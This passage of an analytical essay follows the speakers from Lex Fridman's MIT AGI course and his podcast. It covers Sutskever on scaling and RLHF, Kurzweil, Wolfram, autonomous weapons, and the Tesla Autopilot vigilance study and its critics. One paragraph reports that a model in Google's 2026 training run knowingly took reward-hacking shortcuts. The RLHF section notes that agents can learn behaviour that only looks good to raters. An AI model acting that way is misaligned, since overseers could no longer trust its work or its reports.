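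By November 2025 Sutskever saw limits to scaling. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the period from about 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field now needed new ideas again. He said training text was running out, and he didn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He also said models still generalised "dramatically worse than people", and gave the example of a teenager who can learn to drive in about ten hours. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but has a less successful career than a classmate who did nearly as well after 100 hours.

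Kurzweil and Tenenbaum had therefore identified a real weakness, but it held the field back much less than they expected. Networks that companies trained on huge data sets can now explain pictures like the one of Obama. Tenenbaum has since used such models in his own work, and *From Word Models to World Models* (Tenenbaum, 2024) describes combining them with probabilistic models for reasoning.

It is harder to say whether Sutskever was right about further scaling. METR's time horizons have kept growing quickly in the year since, but companies had already moved much of their effort from predicting text to reinforcement learning. The growth therefore doesn't show what scaling text prediction further would have achieved.

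One of his complaints hardly changed between 2018 and 2025. In 2018 he thought engineers were plainly wrong to freeze a model after training it, since training is where "the magic really happens". In 2025 he imagined a superintelligent AI as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns each job by doing it.

### Merging with AI

Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially well past 2045. He estimated that hardware improves about a thousandfold per decade, which means doubling every year. He also cited a study of 23 engineering problems in which better software had brought an average gain of about 26,000-fold, equivalent to doubling about every eight months.

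A student asked him for something that had not grown exponentially, and he named the spread of democracy. He also brought up chess computers, whose ratings have risen linearly, but counted them as exponential because the rating scale is logarithmic. A steady rise in rating does mean that the odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially, but it is just as reasonable to measure skill by the rating itself, in which case the growth is linear.

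He was relaxed about jobs. By his figures, farms and factories employed 63% of American workers in 1900 and 11% in 2015, while total jobs grew from 24 million to 142 million. He couldn't say what the new jobs would be, and called that the political problem. He thought people would be able to do the new jobs by enhancing their intelligence, as they already had through education and smartphones.

Kurzweil also used this merger to answer films in which AI fights humanity. He saw no single AI to fight, since there were already about three billion smartphones, and he thought it mattered little whether a device was in a pocket or in the brain. But the number of phones only shows how many people use AI, and a few companies control the most capable models those phones connect to.

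Asked about catastrophic risk, Kurzweil recommended following the example of biotechnology, whose researchers had met at Asilomar in California more than 40 years earlier to agree on safety guidelines. He thought the guidelines had worked very well, and AI researchers had recently held their own meeting at Asilomar. Yet he called AI the most daunting technology, because no subroutine could guarantee its safety and "intelligence is inherently not controllable." He said people should avoid ever facing a much smarter AI intent on destroying them, and that anyone who did face one would need to find another AI to take their side.

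This weakens Kurzweil's comparison between AI and biotechnology. He thought technical safeguards were possible in biotechnology, so guidelines could include them. If AI has no equivalent, researchers at a similar meeting can agree on good intentions but have much less to prescribe.

MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) describes a lecture Kurzweil gave at MIT that October. He called the threats from AI real but said, "We are not doomed to fail to control any of these risks." The two statements are compatible, since a risk can be manageable without any guarantee that it will be managed, but the emphasis had shifted. He also forecast that molecule-sized robots would connect brains to the cloud in the 2030s and that human intelligence would expand a millionfold by 2045.

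Those dates are still ahead, but one of his forecasts moved later between the two talks. In 2018 he said that medicine was about a decade away from adding more than a year of life expectancy every year. In 2025, almost eight years later, he gave the date as roughly 2032, which was only about three years closer.

### Five hundred clicks

Sutskever thought AI agents would more likely than not eventually be "dramatically smarter than us", so people would need a reliable way to give them goals. He presented a method from OpenAI's safety team, learning from human preferences, later called RLHF. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and clicks on the better one. A program fits a reward function to the clicks, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent to score highly on it. The person keeps comparing new clips as the agent improves.

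Sutskever skipped the mathematics of the fitting step. The usual formula turns the total rewards of two clips, *R*(A) and *R*(B), into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*R*(B) − *R*(A)))

If the current reward function gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If they keep choosing B, the program lowers the reward for what happens in A and raises it for what happens in B.

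OpenAI taught a simulated leg to do backflips, a goal that would be hard to specify in a formula, using about 500 clicks that each chose between two options. Each click carries at most one bit of information, so the goal took no more than about 500 bits, roughly a line of 60 characters. Atari games took several thousand clicks. In a racing game, people used clicks to teach a car to stay right behind another one instead of trying to win. The method saves human effort, but the agent still needs a great many attempts.

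If EthicalCar used this method, competitors wouldn't have to write down a penalty for hitting a pedestrian, but their clicks would still imply one, and other people might click differently. People also judge only what they see in the clip, so the agent may learn behavior that only looks good on screen.

Sutskever ended by saying that alignment is a technical problem that has to be solved, while choosing the right goals will be "a very challenging political problem". When someone asked him to elaborate, he said that a few people at OpenAI were working on it full-time but that he had no firm opinion yet. The distinction is useful, but the technical method also involves political choices, because whoever runs the training has to decide whose clicks count and how to handle disagreement.

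By 2025 he thought people needed to see powerful AI before they could deal with it. He told Patel that "the whole problem is the power" and that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because even most people who work on it can't imagine what it will become.

Wolfram had spent decades studying simple programs that produce very complicated behaviour, and in *Computational Universe* he asked what one of them was trying to do. The question has no good answer. Nobody would say the weather has a purpose in the human sense, even though one could describe it as trying to even out the temperature between the poles and the tropics. Wolfram concluded that purposes have to come from people and that it makes no sense to generate them automatically. An AI could automate anything people can describe, but people would still have to say what they want.

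Wolfram proposed writing an "AI constitution" in a symbolic language precise enough for a computer to execute, much as some people write contracts in code. He thought his Wolfram Language was most of the way to being such a language. EthicalCar suggests that precision is not the main difficulty, since people can disagree even about a single exact number. If Tegmark was right about self-preservation, a goal can also be unsafe even if it comes from humans.

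Wolfram kept to his view of goals in Northeastern University's *Stephen Wolfram Shares His Vision for Humanity's AI Future*, where he said that AIs could explore a vast range of possible computations but could not answer the question of where people want to go.

### Weapons and human control

Moyes's organisation, Article 36, is a British non-profit that works to prevent unnecessary or unacceptable harm from weapons. He spoke about autonomous weapons, which were already the subject of international negotiations. According to Glasp's *Autonomous Weapons Systems Policy* (2018), an automated summary of his talk, he proposed that governments organise the debate around "meaningful human control".

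Moyes thought people had a reasonable amount of control over a ship's anti-missile system, for example. It fires automatically, but an operator who understands how it works decides when to switch it on and off, and human commanders set the limits within which it attacks. By this standard, a person need not approve every shot but must know roughly what the machine will do and where. A weapon that learns its behaviour from data could fail this standard, even with an off switch, if nobody can predict what it will attack.

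Governments have reasons to want more autonomy in weapons, since it can speed up decisions and keep soldiers out of danger. Moyes was concerned about machines deciding to kill people, and about who would be responsible when they did. He expected the United Nations talks to be slow because individual states can block them, and he looked to campaign groups and public pressure to maintain some restraint in the meantime. He was still arguing for restraint in June 2023, when he gave evidence for the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems* (2023).

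## How the lectures turned into a podcast

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist who studies emotion, took part in the AGI class (6.S099) but asked for a conversation instead of a lecture. In his opening lecture, Fridman promised more conversations on video. One of these was the spring 2018 interview with Max Tegmark, which later became episode 1 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. In his introduction to the recording, Fridman called it part of 6.S099 and sent viewers to the course website for other lectures and conversations. He also apologised for the sound, because radio interference had nearly ruined it and nobody in his group was an audio engineer.

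My Podcast Data's *Lex Fridman Podcast* dates the audio version to 26 August 2018. The feed was presented as an extension of the courses and included an excerpt from Sutskever's lecture, which the podcast's notes credited to the AGI course. For a while, then, it carried both lectures and interviews.

At least five of the class's lecturers later came back as podcast guests. The table gives the first numbered episode for each.

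| Lecturer | Episode | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Wolfram | 89 | 2020 |
| Ilya Sutskever | 94 | 2020 |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett | 129 | 2020 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 321 | 2022 |
| Marc Raibert | 412 | 2024 |

Andrej Karpathy was a guest on the podcast in 2022, but it is unclear whether he gave his planned course lecture. The AI researcher Joscha Bach was a guest in 2020, 2021 and 2023. He is on neither the course schedule nor MIT's list of recordings, so there is no good reason to count him as a course lecturer.

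### From explaining to asking

In the interviews, guests could talk about things they would probably have left out of a lecture. Sutskever had explained in class why neural networks can be trained at all, and in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* he described how he came to believe in large ones. In 2010 James Martens trained a ten-layer network from scratch. Sutskever reasoned that a person can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second, when a neuron has time to fire only about ten times, so ten layers might be enough. His main doubt was whether there would be enough computing power, until Alex Krizhevsky wrote very fast code for training networks on images.

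Fridman also asked about subjects far from engineering. He opened the conversations with Tegmark and the neuroscientist Christof Koch by asking whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Christof Koch*, Koch said yes, because there are around 100 billion galaxies, each with at least 100 billion stars. Tegmark guessed that no other civilisation in the observable universe had built telescopes. He pointed out that nobody knows the chance of such a civilisation arising on a given planet, even to within many powers of ten. If that chance is small enough, even the number of stars Koch cited would not make another such civilisation likely.

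Both men spent longer on consciousness, which matters for AGI because a machine might behave intelligently without feeling anything. Koch argued that intelligence is what a system does, while consciousness is what it experiences. People who are dreaming are conscious, as are some patients who cannot move or respond. He described a test that sends a magnetic pulse into the brain and measures the complexity of the electrical response. He said the test had been right every time in people already known to be conscious or unconscious. Computers have no comparable brain, so he thought researchers would need a theory of what makes matter conscious to assess them.

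Tegmark thought people could probably build AGI without such a theory but should have one first if they wanted it to turn out well. To show that experience matters even when behaviour doesn't change, he asked Fridman to imagine surgery in which one drug paralyses him but leaves him feeling all the pain, and another then erases the memory. Fridman conceded that the experience itself had value.

The psychologist Steven Pinker disagreed with Tegmark about the danger of AI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Steven Pinker*, he said that people confuse intelligence with a will to power because evolution gave humans both. He also rejected the scenario in which an AI kills people because it was told to cure cancer. He argued that a system clever enough to find a cure would also understand that nobody meant this, and that engineers would test such a system before letting it control anything important.

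Fridman called Pinker's view refreshingly rational and said he found it a little offensive to suggest that engineers would forget about safety. He did present Pinker with Sam Harris's counterargument that people should worry now because nobody knows when the threat will arrive. But the warning about flawed objectives in Fridman's own lecture would have been a better objection.

Pinker's argument assumes that a system which understands what people want will also pursue it. In Google's 2026 training run, the model often described its shortcuts as reward hacking and took them anyway, so it apparently had some grasp that they weren't what people wanted. His point about testing is stronger, though it depends on engineers having enough time and a test that works.

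### When the course label disappeared

Fridman still introduced Koch's interview as part of 6.S099 and asked viewers to suggest other people for the course. The Lex Fridman Podcast's written notes for the interview also mentioned the course. Pinker's video has no introduction, and the notes in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Steven Pinker* (2018), dated 17 October, don't mention the course.

Fridman used the MIT label again in episode 14 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Kyle Vogt*, saying the conversation was part of both the "MIT Artificial General Intelligence series" and the Artificial Intelligence podcast. Vogt, the president of the self-driving car company Cruise, knew about the class and mentioned how many people were taking it. As a student, he had used MIT's January break to fly to California on a one-way ticket and join the start-up that became Twitch.

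By the next episode, with Leslie Kaelbling, Fridman was calling the series just the Artificial Intelligence podcast "at MIT and beyond". He dropped "at MIT and beyond" in episode 18, with Elon Musk. He therefore stopped presenting the interviews as part of the class in early 2019, shortly before the Musk episode.

The podcast still had AI in its name when Sutskever appeared in 2020. Later that year, Fridman renamed it the Lex Fridman Podcast in *Now in ASCII + Name Change*. He said most people called it that anyway and that he was already interviewing historians, writers and athletes. The old name had also intimidated guests from nearby fields, including neuroscience, although his second guest had been a neuroscientist.

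### The Autopilot study

Musk came on the podcast because of Fridman's research. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. Earlier research on automation suggested that people are bad at this because their attention drifts when they have little to do. In April 2019 Fridman's group published *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, which reported that the drivers the group had filmed stayed attentive.

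Cameras recorded the drivers and the road, and the researchers matched the video with data from the car. They examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and found 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. Several people reviewed each situation until they agreed whether the driver had responded in time. They concluded that the driver had in every case, which the researchers called "functional vigilance".

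*MIT Study*, a summary by the reader Rei on the technology site Slashdot, gives more figures. The cars covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of tricky situations and reacted quickly in 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other", and none involved a slow response or a missed problem. Rei gives a slightly lower total of 8,682 tricky situations, but the difference is too small to matter.

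The paper offered two explanations. Drivers learned Autopilot's limits by using it, and the system ran into trouble often enough to stop them trusting it too much. The second explanation fits the figures, which work out to one tricky situation for about every 13 miles on Autopilot. Rei pointed out that drivers may therefore pay less attention if the system improves and problems become rare.

A perfect score over that many cases is impressive, but the drivers covered only about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. By Fridman's own figure from the driving class, Americans drive almost 900 times as far for each fatal accident, so the study provides very little evidence about fatal crashes. It also started from moments when Autopilot was switched off, so it would have missed any case in which a driver overlooked a hazard, left Autopilot on and didn't crash.

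### What the critics said

The journalist Edward Niedermeyer made the most detailed criticism in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. Many participants were Tesla owners who had volunteered through flyers, social networks and online forums. Niedermeyer thought such people were likely to be fans of the company, and in some cases shareholders, with a reason to drive well on camera. Other participants drove MIT-owned cars, but only after the researchers had checked their criminal and driving records and given them more training than an ordinary buyer gets.

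One of the drivers commented under Rei's summary that they had answered a flyer at a Tesla service centre. They estimated that they remembered the cameras and paid extra attention only about 1% of the time. This weakens the concern that being filmed made drivers more attentive, at least for this driver, but it doesn't address the concern about who volunteered.

Niedermeyer also quoted Musk as saying that serious accidents almost always involved experienced users who had become complacent. If so, experience can make drivers less careful as well as teach them the system's limits. US investigators had blamed one fatal Autopilot crash partly on Tesla's failure to monitor drivers properly and to restrict where they could use the system, but the study tested neither safeguard.

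The Drive acknowledged that the paper had warned against sweeping conclusions and that Musk had quoted it selectively. Niedermeyer admitted that he was not a neutral observer, as Fridman had blocked him on Twitter after he criticised DeepTraffic. The article gave Fridman no space to respond, though The Drive offered to publish a reply.

Missy Cummings, then a professor at Duke University who had advised the US road safety regulator, called the study "deeply flawed" and criticised its methods and small sample. Anima Anandkumar, then director of research at the chipmaker Nvidia, said Fridman should have put it through peer review before seeking press coverage. According to The Drive, he blocked her too. Her objection to the procedure didn't show that the result was wrong, but reviewers would probably have asked about the choice of drivers.

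Fridman answered part of the criticism in his introduction to the *Elon Musk* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that Tesla had never funded his research, that he had never owned a Tesla car or Tesla shares, and that he had never spoken to Musk before. These statements addressed money but not his enthusiasm for Autopilot, which he had told Pinker six months earlier was among the greatest large-scale uses of AI in the world. During the Musk interview, he acknowledged that the drivers he had studied were a small subset and asked whether the result would hold more widely.

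Researchers at MIT's AgeLab, where Fridman had done the work, continued to study the question. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2020), in *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*, examined the moments when drivers take over. A 2021 study using MIT data found that drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on. Loveday (2021), in *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study*, considered this interesting but unsurprising, while Fabiani (2021), in *New MIT study confirms Tesla’s autopilot is indeed unsafe*, took it as proof that Autopilot is unsafe. The study doesn't prove that, because it measured glances and not crashes. It also doesn't strictly contradict Fridman's result, since a driver can look away more often and still take over in time, but it suggests that "vigilance" overstates what he measured.

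The 2019 paper later disappeared from MIT's website. Its removal alone doesn't show that the data were wrong. The abstract is still available in a copy made by a member of a Tesla owners' forum.

### The interview with Musk

Musk had already quoted the study on Twitter when Tesla offered Fridman the interview. Fridman accepted on condition that he controlled the questions and decided what to publish, and he said he cut nothing of substance.

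Fridman and Musk disagreed mainly about cameras that watch the driver, which Fridman had recommended since his first driving class. Musk thought they made sense only while the car was no more reliable than a person. He compared drivers to the operators who once controlled lifts by hand, and said he would be "shocked" if, by the next year at the latest, human intervention did not make the car less safe. Tesla still required drivers to supervise after that deadline passed. According to Fabiani, US regulators began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 over 11 accidents that had injured 17 people and killed one.

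Fridman called Musk's prediction "a really powerful statement" and then asked again about monitoring drivers. He told listeners in the introduction that he disagreed with Musk on this, but during the exchange he didn't ask what evidence Musk had for such a short timetable.

### Why the podcast grew

The podcast's audience grew sharply after the Musk interview, but Fridman was getting prominent guests well before it. *Lexicap*, Karpathy's collection of transcripts, lists the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio as episode 4, and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI researcher Stuart Russell also came on before Musk. The courses had given Fridman an audience, a reason to invite such people and an MIT address to write from.

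The two explanations also overlap, because Tesla approached him about research he had done at MIT. The courses probably account for his early guests, and Musk accounts for much of the jump in listeners in 2019. Separating the two effects would require monthly audience figures from before and after April 2019.

Neither explanation accounts for most of the growth. The Artificial Intelligence podcast had about 35.4 million listens and views by 31 May 2020. Fridman's YouTube channel now has about 855 million views, roughly 24 times as many. The two counts don't cover exactly the same material, but the gap is so large that most of the audience must have come after the classes had ended and more than a year after the first Musk interview. By then Fridman was interviewing politicians and athletes as well as scientists, and this wider range of guests is a more likely reason for the later growth.

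### Fridman's standing

People at MIT have praised Fridman mainly for making science accessible. Gary Gensler, a professor at its business school, described his machine learning courses as "online before online became such the vogue." The physicist Frank Wilczek said Fridman helped people understand science and worked at a higher intellectual level than many journalists. Manolis Kellis, a computational biologist, called him a listener with no agenda. Wilczek and Kellis have both been guests on the podcast, so they have experienced his interviewing firsthand but have also benefited from it.

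Other researchers doubt his rigour. Lior Pachter, a computational biologist at Caltech, told Business Insider that some scientists feared Fridman was adding to a "cacophony of misinformation". An anonymous AI researcher suggested that he had given up academic rigour for fame. Journalists have objected more to his interviews with powerful people. Helen Lewis wrote in The Atlantic that he let Donald Trump make false claims unchallenged in 2024, and Haaretz made a similar complaint about his interview with Benjamin Netanyahu.

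Much of the praise and criticism concerns different skills. Asking simple questions and letting the guest talk works well when a scientist is explaining an idea, as Koch did with his test for consciousness. It works less well when the guest has a product to sell or an election to win, because listeners depend on the interviewer to question doubtful claims. The Autopilot dispute was about Fridman's research, so his skill as a teacher has no bearing on it.

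Fridman still works at MIT, where he has been a research scientist at the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems since 2022. The laboratory's director, Sertac Karaman, has praised his ideas and research, but Karaman is hardly neutral, since he gave a guest talk in the first driving class. By 2024 Fridman lived in Texas, but MIT still paid him and he regularly came to campus. Until December 2025 he also did research for a centre that MIT runs with a Saudi science agency.
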